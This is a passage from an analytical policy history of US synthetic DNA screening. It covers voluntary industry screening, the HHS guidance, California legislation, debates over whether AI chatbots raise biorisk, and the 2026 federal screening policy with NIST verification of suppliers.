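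That summer seven companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis and worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. They wanted to have sensible rules in place before a disaster and to avoid more laws like the one on smallpox. It is hard to say how much the article contributed, since scientists and companies had discussed screening at a conference in Berkeley the month before. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

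In December 2006 the federal advisory board recommended that the government develop and mandate common screening standards, and that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that met them. But the board warned that a workable regulation would be hard to write, because scientists disagreed about how to decide which sequences belonged to a dangerous agent.

Officials from several agencies began working on a response in June 2007 and chose voluntary guidance. They reasoned that guidance would be easier to revise than a law as the science changed and would not require a new regulatory office. In Kingdon's terms, the window produced only a voluntary policy, and the board's proposal to use federal grants as leverage had to wait for another window.

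### The industry consortium and the 2010 guidance

While officials worked on the guidance, companies argued about how thorough screening should be. A group of German firms drafted a code under which an expert would examine any worrying match. In 2009 two of the largest sellers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper system that would automatically compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences, without human review. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the cheaper system would catch less than the methods many companies already used, and by September its proponents had withdrawn it.

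On November 19, 2009, GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron and two other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Members agreed to check every gene order and every customer, have an expert review any possible pathogen or toxin sequence, and keep records for eight years. The dispute suggests that voluntary rules do not always settle at the cheapest standard, since GeneArt and DNA2.0 gave way to criticism from people whose good opinion they needed. A small company that competes only on price would have less reason to care about such criticism.

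HHS published its draft guidance eight days later and the final version in October 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal study, calls it the first national guidance of its kind. The guidance covered double-stranded DNA, the form in which companies sell whole genes. In it, HHS told sellers to look for sequences from agents already controlled under select agent or export rules. Companies therefore did not have to judge for themselves what was dangerous, but the guidance did not cover threats that were not on a list.

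Some companies complained that the government had set a lower standard than their own. The guidance told a company to flag an order only if its closest match was a controlled agent, while IGSC members had experts review all the matches. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the guidance because it would cost little and other countries could copy it easily. She also advised the government to resist calls for stricter oversight.

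### Horsepox and the 2023 revision

In 2017 news emerged that a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA. Horsepox does not endanger people, but many scientists had thought a virus with such a large genome would be too difficult to make this way. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that the orders raised no alarm at the IGSC because horsepox was not a controlled agent. The sellers had followed the rules and Evans was a legitimate customer, but the case showed that the science had advanced faster than the lists of controlled agents.

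In November 2017 the IGSC published a new protocol that required yearly updates to its shared database and limited sales of controlled sequences to genuine research institutions. It is unclear how far this was a response to horsepox. The consortium estimated that its members had about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. The Arms Control Association treats the remaining 20 percent as unscreened, which probably overstates the gap, since companies can screen orders without joining the consortium.

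The federal response took much longer. HHS had promised in 2010 to review its guidance regularly, but officials made no concerted attempt until 2018, when the White House science office began a review. HHS held several meetings that year before the effort lapsed. It restarted in August 2020 with a request for public comments. HHS published a draft in April 2022 and the final revision in October 2023.

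| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Double-stranded DNA | DNA and RNA, single- or double-stranded |
| Shortest stretch to check | 200 letters | 50 letters |
| Sequences of concern | Those from controlled agents | Also others that contribute to disease or toxicity |
| Who should act | DNA sellers | Sellers, resellers, makers of benchtop synthesizers, research institutions and users |
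| Records | Eight years | At least three years, and eight if possible |

Most people who commented on the draft liked its wider scope but found the new definition of a worrying sequence vague. HHS had moved from a list of agents toward a judgment about what a sequence does, as the White House later did in its ban on risky research. But HHS admitted in the guidance that a full database of harmful sequences might not exist yet. Companies therefore had to screen for more kinds of danger without an official list, and several respondents warned that this would raise their costs.

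The 2023 guidance was still voluntary. In a 2024 framework, the White House made much of it a condition of federal research grants, but the next administration withdrew the framework.

### California's four bills

California lawmakers tried to go further than the federal government. In 2020, Assemblymember Rudy Salas introduced a bill to certify DNA sellers and makers of benchtop synthesizers, but it died in committee. His second bill, AB 70, would have required them to join the IGSC or show the state health department that their screening was at least as good. Starting in 2025, anyone receiving state resources would have had to buy from companies that complied, according to Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation. LegiScan's *CA AB70* records that the bill passed the Senate 35 to 0 and the Assembly 67 to 0.

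Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2021. Newsom (2021) objected that the state would have to collect fees from companies before the program existed, which he called unworkable. He also questioned whether "a patchwork of state and federal regulations" was the best approach to an international problem. An industry group had made the same argument that year against a bill in Maryland, whose sponsors withdrew it before a floor vote. The argument is reasonable if a federal rule is coming, but in 2021 there was only the voluntary guidance from 2010.

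Salas asked for much less in a third bill, which Newsom signed in August 2022. It required the California State University, and requested the University of California, to write purchasing guidance that favors sellers with safeguards. Private companies did not have to change anything unless they wanted to sell to those universities.

California passed a binding law in 2026, with a different sponsor and different allies. Two AI policy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, backed Assemblymember Marc Berman's AB 1864, as did the AI company Anthropic. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026) lists no opposition. Newsom approved the bill on September 30. It requires companies that make or sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in California to follow the 2024 federal framework and say publicly that they do. CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) puts the maximum penalty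 at $5,000 per day of violation.

The 2026 law avoids Newsom's first objection because the attorney general enforces it in court, without a new fee-funded program. But it may have strengthened his second objection. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), the law fixes the September 2024 version of the framework as the standard until the legislature changes it. The White House issued its new policy 36 days after Newsom signed the law, so a company may now have to satisfy two sets of rules.

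### Did voluntary screening delay a mandate?

Critics of the voluntary approach can point out that the government answered the advisory board's 2006 report with guidance, then left that guidance unchanged for thirteen years. This fits Kingdon's observation that windows close when people think they have dealt with a problem. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts only three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, compared with 18 from 2022 to early 2026. The count includes reports, letters and bills that did not become law, so it measures attention better than policy, but it does show how little attention screening received after 2010.

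It is less clear what a mandate written in 2006 would have required, because companies had no agreed procedure or shared database. As late as 2010, a National Academies study concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. The smallpox law of 2004 shows what Congress could produce without that groundwork. Later lawmakers had much more to use, and Salas wrote the IGSC's protocol directly into AB 70.

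Support for a screening requirement also shifted while screening was voluntary. Gronvall, who had warned against stricter oversight in 2010, testified for Maryland's certification bill in 2021. Mehta and Hopkins consider the industry's support for binding rules unusual, and large sellers such as Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed federal bills. These companies are probably acting partly out of self-interest, since a mandate would bind their competitors too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules written around the largest companies could shut out smaller ones.

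Widespread screening may not be effective. In 2024 researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 companies had filled disguised test orders related to the 1918 influenza virus, and 12 of those companies belonged to the IGSC. The consortium replied that the test was misleading because the sellers knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories. That objection is fair for the customer check, but it does not show what the companies would have sent to a stranger.

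The voluntary approach was probably the right choice in 2007 but became harder to defend after about 2010, once companies had a common protocol. By then the government could have required its grant holders to buy from companies that followed the protocol, without writing the technical rules itself. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research center, found that most companies already complied with the guidance and that a condition on federal grants would give the rest a strong incentive to comply. The advisory board had recommended that condition nine years earlier, and the government could have imposed it without a new law.

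## The first AI window, 2023 to January 2025

For most of the years after 2006, DNA screening interested only a few officials, scientists and companies. It gained a much larger audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within a year, the head of another AI company had told senators that chatbots might soon help people carry out biological attacks, and President Biden had signed an order on AI that called for new screening standards.

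### The warnings of 2023

One early warning came from a class exercise at MIT, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Three groups of non-scientists spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Soice, Rocha and colleagues concluded that chatbots would put dangerous viruses within reach of people with little laboratory training. The evidence for this was thin. They called the class a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment, and no group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the result could not show that chatbots helped more than a search engine would have.

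They wanted independent tests of new models before release, the removal of the riskiest biology papers from training data, and screening of all synthetic DNA. The screening proposal predated ChatGPT. Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the exercise, was affiliated with the foundation behind SecureDNA, a free screening system. In Kingdon's terms, he was a policy entrepreneur who already had a proposal when AI created a new problem he could attach it to.

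Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, considered it an open question whether the chatbots of the time were any better than search engines for learning dangerous material. But a chatbot can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and raise points the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink thought this might have helped Aum Shinrikyo, whose chief scientist was a trained virologist but may not have understood the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces.

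Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified about AI and biological risk before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on July 25, 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) reported that Anthropic had spent six months studying the risk with biosecurity experts. AI systems could already supply some of the specialist knowledge an attacker would need, he wrote, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that, without new safeguards, they would supply all of it within two to three years. Amodei gave only an outline of the findings in public and offered senators private briefings. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented outside scientists from checking the claim.

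He asked Congress to tighten control over advanced chips and trained models, to require safety tests before companies released new models, and to fund the science of testing. He admitted that strict tests might slow AI development considerably. Four days earlier, Anthropic and six other companies had promised the White House to test their models voluntarily, and he wanted a law to go further.

The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists three Democrats and two Republicans as present. Both parties were alarmed, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. One speaker, quoted in *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, warned that without quick action Congress could "decay into not just partisanship, but inaction".

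### Bletchley and Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Two days later, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that named biotechnology as an area of particular concern but set no binding rules. More practically, Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute to test new models.

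The American order had more force. It required companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biological design tools need much less computing than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them. ESM3, a protein-design model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the biological threshold but 1 percent of the general one.

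Companies above either threshold had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests. Until the government issued guidance on testing, the order required them to include the results of any tests they had run on whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain. A company did not need permission to release a model, even if its test results were bad.

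| Instruction in the order | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report on the largest models and on biological models | 90 days | No permanent rule before the order's repeal |
| Homeland Security assesses how AI could help people make biological and other weapons | 180 days | Report published in 2024 |
| Defense Department commissions a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | 120 days to sign the contract | Study published in March 2025 |
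| White House science office writes a DNA-screening framework | 180 days | Published on April 29, 2024 |
| Agencies that fund research require grant holders to buy from companies that follow the framework | 180 days after the framework | Due to apply from April 26, 2025, but the next administration replaced the framework |

### The screening framework and the bill in Congress

Biden's order justified its section on DNA by stating that AI could substantially increase the risk of someone misusing synthetic DNA. The order placed a condition on research grants that the government's biosecurity advisers had recommended in 2006. The evidence about DNA had hardly changed in 2023, but the White House was already writing a long order about AI, so its staff could add a section on screening.

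The deadline worked unusually well. The 180 days ended on a Saturday, and the White House science office published the framework the following Monday. HHS, which had no deadline, had taken more than three years to revise its voluntary guidance. In the framework, the science office asked DNA sellers and makers of benchtop synthesizers to declare publicly that they checked orders and customers, reported suspicious orders and kept records. It gave them until October 2026 to adopt the stricter sequence checks in HHS's 2023 guidance.

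Sellers did not have to comply, but those that refused would lose customers with federal grants. Customers without grants could still buy from sellers that didn't screen. The condition on grants was due to take effect three months after the 2025 inauguration, so it also depended on the next president.

A law would have avoided both problems. In July 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have required HHS to write binding screening rules for sellers and equipment makers. No committee in either chamber voted on it, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Eshoo, its House sponsor, retired at the same time. The order may have made the bill look less urgent, since officials could say the White House was already dealing with screening.

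### The first experiments on uplift

Amodei and the MIT class had shown that chatbots could supply relevant information, but not that they helped more than the internet did. Researchers tried to measure the difference in two experiments in January 2024.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an experiment by RAND, a research organization that advises governments, on whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. In the main comparison, twelve teams of three researchers played terrorists or mercenaries planning an attack in one of four scenarios. Each scenario had one team with only the internet and two teams that also had one of two chatbots. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Eight specialists in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility.

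Teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average and teams without one scored 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. One of the chatbots refused many questions, and its users went back to Google. An additional team of chatbot experts scored highest, but the researchers attributed its success to careful reading of published papers, not to the chatbot.

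The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Its published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues found that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Only four teams had internet access alone, so one weak team could noticeably shift their average.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger test, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on written tasks covering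 five stages of making and using a biological weapon, and graders did not know who had used the model.

GPT-4 raised average accuracy scores by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students on a 10-point scale. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made, which is standard practice because many comparisons will probably produce a "significant" result by luck. But OpenAI noted that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It described the result as "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

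The two experiments' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. RAND's test probably could not have detected a gain about as large as the one OpenAI measured among biologists, although the two scales are not directly comparable. OpenAI suggested that its unrestricted model, larger sample and different scoring might explain why it saw a small benefit and RAND saw none. Readers simplified both results. *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on*, a LessWrong post, described OpenAI's mild but inconclusive gain as no effect.

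### The sceptics' case and the reply

The most thorough sceptical account, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024), reviewed the published evidence and concluded that current AI systems did not pose an immediate biological risk. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that regulation could affect, and others were at universities and a British research institute.

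On chatbots, they argued that information is only the beginning of an attack. An attacker also has to obtain materials, make the organism, test it and spread it, which requires equipment and skills that people learn by doing. The review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Nobody had tested whether better information from a chatbot made the later steps more likely to succeed. A federal commission on biotechnology had also concluded in January 2024 that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk, because they provided nothing new.

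Biological design tools had different limits. AlphaFold, the best-known system for predicting protein shapes, does not really model physics or chemistry, and its predictions had been less useful in drug discovery than experimentally measured structures. Data on pathogens is expensive and scattered, so the tools might improve slowly and unevenly.

The review also criticized thresholds based on computing power. Smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, and design tools can be useful with very little computing. The lower threshold in Biden's order also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could avoid it by adding enough other data. This objection to computing thresholds is strong, and the order's drafters partly anticipated it by letting the Commerce Department change the technical conditions. But a threshold only needs to identify models that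 deserve a closer look, and computing power is one of the few things a regulator can know before anyone tests the model.

Peppin and colleagues wrote that it would be irresponsible to read their review as a dismissal of the risk. They wanted studies of the whole process of an attack, and more attention to models built for biology.

The simplest reply from people who took the danger more seriously was that a small experiment that finds no significant effect has not shown that there is none. Peppin and colleagues list 45 participants for the RAND study, but the judges scored plans rather than individual participants, so the main comparison had only twelve results. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND had tested only planning, so its broad conclusion about the risk of an attack may have been overstated. This reply also weakens the case for alarm, since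 nobody had shown that a chatbot improved anyone's laboratory work.

OpenAI also raised a problem with the usual bar for statistical significance. Researchers set it high to avoid announcing effects that do not exist, but this makes a safety test more likely to miss a real danger, which may be worse than raising a false alarm. OpenAI could not say how large a gain in accuracy should cause concern.

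The most important reply to the sceptics is that Amodei's serious warning was about 2025 and 2026, so experiments on the models of 2023 could neither confirm nor refute it. He had told senators in 2023 that chatbots were unreliable. By the time the sceptical review appeared, OpenAI had released a newer model, o1, which the company said could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable beginners to make one. The sceptics were probably right about the systems they reviewed, but politicians were deciding whether to prepare for later ones.

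### How the window closed

The first major defeat was in California. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, including mass deaths from biological weapons. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 over opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

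Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost when a smaller, specialized model could be just as dangerous. This was a reasonable criticism for biology, since a design tool such as ESM3 would have fallen far below the bill's threshold. However, no alternative bill covering such models was ready.

Biden's order was already in danger by then. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Donald Trump won the election in November. He revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office; a federal law would have taken longer to undo. The order's entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, now lists it as defunct. The person who had kept the window open had left office, which is one of Kingdon's five reasons for a window to close.

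The next international summit, in Paris in February 2025, confirmed the change of tone. The organizers had dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a "total reversal in the US federal stance", but also identifies early signs of it late in Biden's term, when officials increasingly presented the government as a partner of the AI industry.

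### What survived

Some of what the window produced outlasted the order:

- The safety institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both continued to test models.
- The companies' own policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a policy in 2023 that tied stricter safeguards to the results of tests, including tests on biological weapons. A company can rewrite such a policy whenever it likes.
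- The text of the screening framework. California wrote it into its 2026 screening law, and the White House returned to the condition on grants that November.
- The research the order commissioned. The National Academies finished their study after the repeal, because the government had already signed the contract.

The reporting thresholds did not survive. They depended entirely on the order, and Congress had not written them into law.

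### Was the window too small?

Seven weeks before Trump took office, Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) that the window ChatGPT opened had been too small for what safety advocates wanted to achieve. They had sought binding rules for dangers that mostly did not exist yet, so regulation would have imposed immediate burdens for future benefits. He thought they had used up goodwill and united their opponents, and would have done better to concentrate on building institutions such as the safety institutes.

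Biology was his main example of lost credibility. He called AI-designed pathogens an attractive "political hook" that made an abstract risk easy for politicians to picture. He said some politicians came to believe the danger was more urgent than the evidence justified, and trusted the advocates less when studies found little uplift. He does not name any of these politicians, so it is hard to check how common the reaction was. Amodei's testimony was carefully worded, which suggests that some of the exaggeration happened as others repeated the warnings. At least one person tried to correct the record. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, publicized RAND's negative result partly because its writer had shared earlier claims.

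Later events do not fit this part of Leicht's argument well. Biology was one of the few parts of the AI safety agenda that the next administration kept. Trump's order of May 2025 called for a revised screening framework. The same month, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help beginners make biological weapons. California's screening law passed easily in 2026. If the warnings of 2023 had badly damaged the subject's credibility, politicians would probably have avoided it. But screening had an advantage over rules for AI models, because it applied to a physical product whose largest sellers already accepted checks.

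Leicht was more convincing about opposition. He predicted that the critics of SB 1047 would return better organized, because they now knew one another and had arguments ready. Wiener did win a new law, SB 53, in September 2025, but it mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Rudy Salas's screening bills had followed the same path from a veto to a weaker law. An advocate could see SB 53 as a retreat forced by the earlier defeat, or as a law that would not have existed without the earlier attempt, and the evidence does not show which view is right.

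His advice to build institutions was sound but harder to follow than he implied. Committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills in 2024 to give the American institute a basis in law, but neither bill passed, so a new administration could still rename and redirect the institute. Its focus on testing probably helped it survive, since companies and officials with very different views on regulation could all use the results.

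Leicht admitted that his argument depended on AI becoming dangerous gradually, with smaller accidents along the way that would open better windows. Someone who expected a sudden jump, or who thought 2023 was the only chance, had good reason to ask for as much as possible at once. Whether to wait also depended on the measure. Screening rules had been ready for years and needed little new evidence about AI, so their supporters would have gained almost nothing by waiting. The window probably did come too early for tests that a model had to pass before release, because they needed a science of testing that Amodei himself described as in its infancy.

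## The 2025 executive order and the screening policy of November 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, but the DNA-screening framework was a separate document and remained in place. Three days later he told officials to review everything done under the old order and drop whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. They did not change the framework, and its condition on research grants was still due to take effect on April 26, 2025.

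### A new reason for an old proposal

On May 5, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". Most of it dealt with gain-of-function experiments, but one paragraph gave the White House science office, OSTP, 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework. That paragraph, quoted in a Rutgers University notice, called for a "commonsense approach" and for screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". The call for verifiable screening mattered most, because under the 2024 framework a supplier qualified simply by declaring that it complied.

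The order also extended the penalties for breaking the research rules to violations of the screening rules. It gave officials 180 days to plan for screening in places without federal funding, and told them to propose legislation if they lacked the authority to carry out the plan.

Biden's staff had presented screening as a protection against the misuse of AI. Trump's order presented it alongside the suspicion that Covid-19 came from a laboratory and the complaint that American money had paid for risky work in China. Screening does little to prevent laboratory accidents, since an established virology laboratory will normally pass the customer check and receive its DNA. But its supporters needed a place in an order the president wanted to sign, and a loose connection to the order's subject was enough. They had now attached much the same proposal to concerns about bioterrorism in 2006, AI in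 2023 and laboratory safety in 2025.

AI came back into the argument within three months. The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, was mainly about building AI faster, but a short section on biosecurity warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. The plan recommended that every institution with federal research money use suppliers that check orders and customers, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on voluntary declarations. It also proposed that suppliers share data on suspicious customers and that the government test AI models for national security risks. The administration had dropped "safety" from the name of the government's AI institute the month before, but it accepted the biological danger as a matter of national security.

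Advocates changed their language too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, made an "America First" case for screening in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, presented screening as good for business. Its *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* credits Trump with speeding up a change that had been building for more than a decade.

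Mehta and Hopkins attribute the survival of screening to agreement between the parties on national security, industry support for binding rules, and incidents that kept biosecurity in view. Industry support probably made the most difference under a president who disliked regulation, and few other AI policy proposals had companies asking the government to regulate them. Companies usually complain about the cost of screening. Gammack, who works at a DNA supplier, adds in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening also delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away.

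### Fifteen months without a clear rule

OSTP's 90 days ran out on August 3, 2025. It published the new policy 459 days after the deadline.

In the meantime it was hard to tell what applied. The voluntary guidance of 2023 stayed in place, and ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* still presented its checks as recommendations. The status of the 2024 framework was less clear, and a university purchasing office could reasonably have concluded either that it still applied or that it didn't. A notice on ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* said that agencies would revise or replace the framework, and it was still there in September 2026. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the framework as already "nixed", while a lawyer writing that October treated its next deadline as still in effect.

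Suppliers had good reason to act as if the framework still applied. Many had published the declarations it called for. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, commits the company to updating its statement if the framework changes. Buyers could find such companies on a public list kept by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Keeping a declaration online cost very little, and customers with federal grants might need it again at any time.

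The framework's second stage caused more trouble. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers were supposed to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA) until October 13, 2026, and every stretch of 50 after that. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* warned customers that checks on short pieces would become stricter that month. Suppliers would also have to apply HHS's 2023 definition of a dangerous sequence, which is based on what the sequence does.

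Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to apply this standard. That guidance would have been hard to write. *Beyond Sequence Similarity* (Able, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly by government scientists, argues for screening by function but lists a standard definition of dangerous functions among the unsolved problems. For 23 days, suppliers that wanted to comply had to apply an undefined standard from a framework the government had promised to replace.

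The White House does not seem to have explained the delay in public. In ChinaTalk's opinion, biosecurity "largely fell off their radar" after the order, until a series of alarming AI incidents in 2026 revived the administration's interest. Two more ordinary explanations are at least as plausible. One is that OSTP also had to write the policy on high-risk research, which became public on July 28, 2026, 100 days before the screening policy. The other is that the screening policy relies on verification, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement standards, began its monthly tests of suppliers' screening only in August 2025, the month the policy was due.

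Advocates kept working during the delay. ARI had urged OSTP to have an outside body test suppliers' screening, and suggested NIST. IBBIS and SecureDNA, two nonprofits with free screening tools, helped run NIST's monthly tests, so officials had a working procedure to build on when they finished the policy. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in an open letter for mandatory screening, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported. It is hard to know whether any of this brought the policy forward, but it did mean that the idea had supporters in AI companies, universities and think tanks when OSTP returned to it.

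### What the new policy requires

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on November 5, 2026. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". NTI is a nonprofit that founded IBBIS and has campaigned for screening for years.

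When a university laboratory orders a gene, the supplier must verify the customer and run the sequence through a screener, a checking system that NIST has verified. If the screener flags the order, it reports the flag directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier also looks into the order and reports any concern it cannot resolve. It must keep its records for at least eight years.

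| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| How a supplier qualifies | It declares that it complies | It obtains certification and uses a screener verified by NIST |
| Shortest sequence to check | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who chooses the screening method | The supplier | The supplier, from screeners NIST has verified |
| Reports of suspicious orders | From suppliers | From screeners and suppliers |
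| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | Also a check on each job the machine runs |

The direct reports are an important change because someone who splits an order among several suppliers might look harmless to each of them, while federal investigators could see all the flagged pieces together. George Church proposed a clearinghouse for this purpose in 2004. But the FBI will also receive many reports about ordinary research, since most flagged orders are harmless. NIST is supposed to standardize the procedures and timelines for reporting, and whether investigators can find the few dangerous orders will depend largely on those details.

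The rule on benchtop synthesizers closes part of a gap that worried specialists for years. A check at the time of sale cannot control what a legitimate buyer, or a later owner, makes with the machine. Under the rule, a new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, and it can work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified.

NSTM-6 also seems to cover more of each institution's purchases than the framework did. The framework's condition covered purchases made with federal life sciences money. NTI describes the new duty as falling on the recipient, which is close to what ARI and the AI Action Plan had recommended. If agencies read it that way, a university could not use a private donation to buy DNA from an uncertified supplier.

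The penalties match those for banned research, so one researcher's violation can again count against the whole employer. This gives universities a strong reason to control purchases centrally, because a scientist who orders from a supplier the policy doesn't allow could endanger colleagues' grants.

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply from about October 11, 2027. NIH issued instructions to its grant holders within eight days.

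### What NIST has to do

NIST must write the standards for screening and customer checks, verify the screeners, and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that identifies them. It must also "red-team" screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. The official list addresses a complaint that HHS's 2023 guidance lacked one.

The agency already runs a monthly test, described in NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, in which a supplier receives 1,000 sequences and marks each one "flag" or "no flag". The score depends on 400 of them, half dangerous and half harmless. To pass, a supplier must catch more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and classify more than 75 percent of sequences correctly overall.

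By July 2026 the median supplier caught 96.75 percent of the dangerous sequences, missing six or seven out of 200. This is a good result but only just above the pass mark, and careless suppliers may well stay away because taking part is voluntary. The second pass mark is much looser. If the overall figure covers only the 400 scored sequences, a supplier could wrongly flag about 90 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. Tolerating false alarms is sensible for security, but each one takes up a specialist's time, and a supplier with that many would have trouble competing.

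The tests also lag behind the policy. NIST built its original benchmark from sequences 200 letters long, and as of October 1, 2026, it was still developing one for sequences of 50 letters. Short sequences are harder to classify because 50 letters from a dangerous virus are more likely than a longer stretch to resemble part of a harmless organism's genome.

In June 2025, NIST also placed a real order for DNA containing fragments of smallpox and related viruses, which it uses to develop diagnostic tests. The first supplier flagged the smallpox sequence and questioned NIST about it, so NIST sent the same request to others. Of twelve orders, nine led to some follow-up and three went through without any. Those three were not necessarily failures, because some suppliers may have judged the fragments safe or recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. For the same reason, the exercise shows little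 about how suppliers would treat an unknown customer. Red-teaming will have to include false identities to test that.

Sequences redesigned by AI are another difficulty for screening. NIST worked with Microsoft and the DNA company Twist to test AI-redesigned versions of safe proteins that stood in for dangerous ones. Proteins with the right predicted shape did not necessarily work, which suggests that disguising a toxin with AI is harder than the predictions imply. The finding is less helpful to screeners, who have to judge from the sequence alone whether a redesigned protein would work.

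NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time without assured funding, according to 王. If NIST has not verified enough screeners by October 2027, laboratories will have too few certified suppliers to buy from. Agencies would then have to postpone the requirement or go back to accepting suppliers' declarations.

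### Buyers, machines and methods outside the policy

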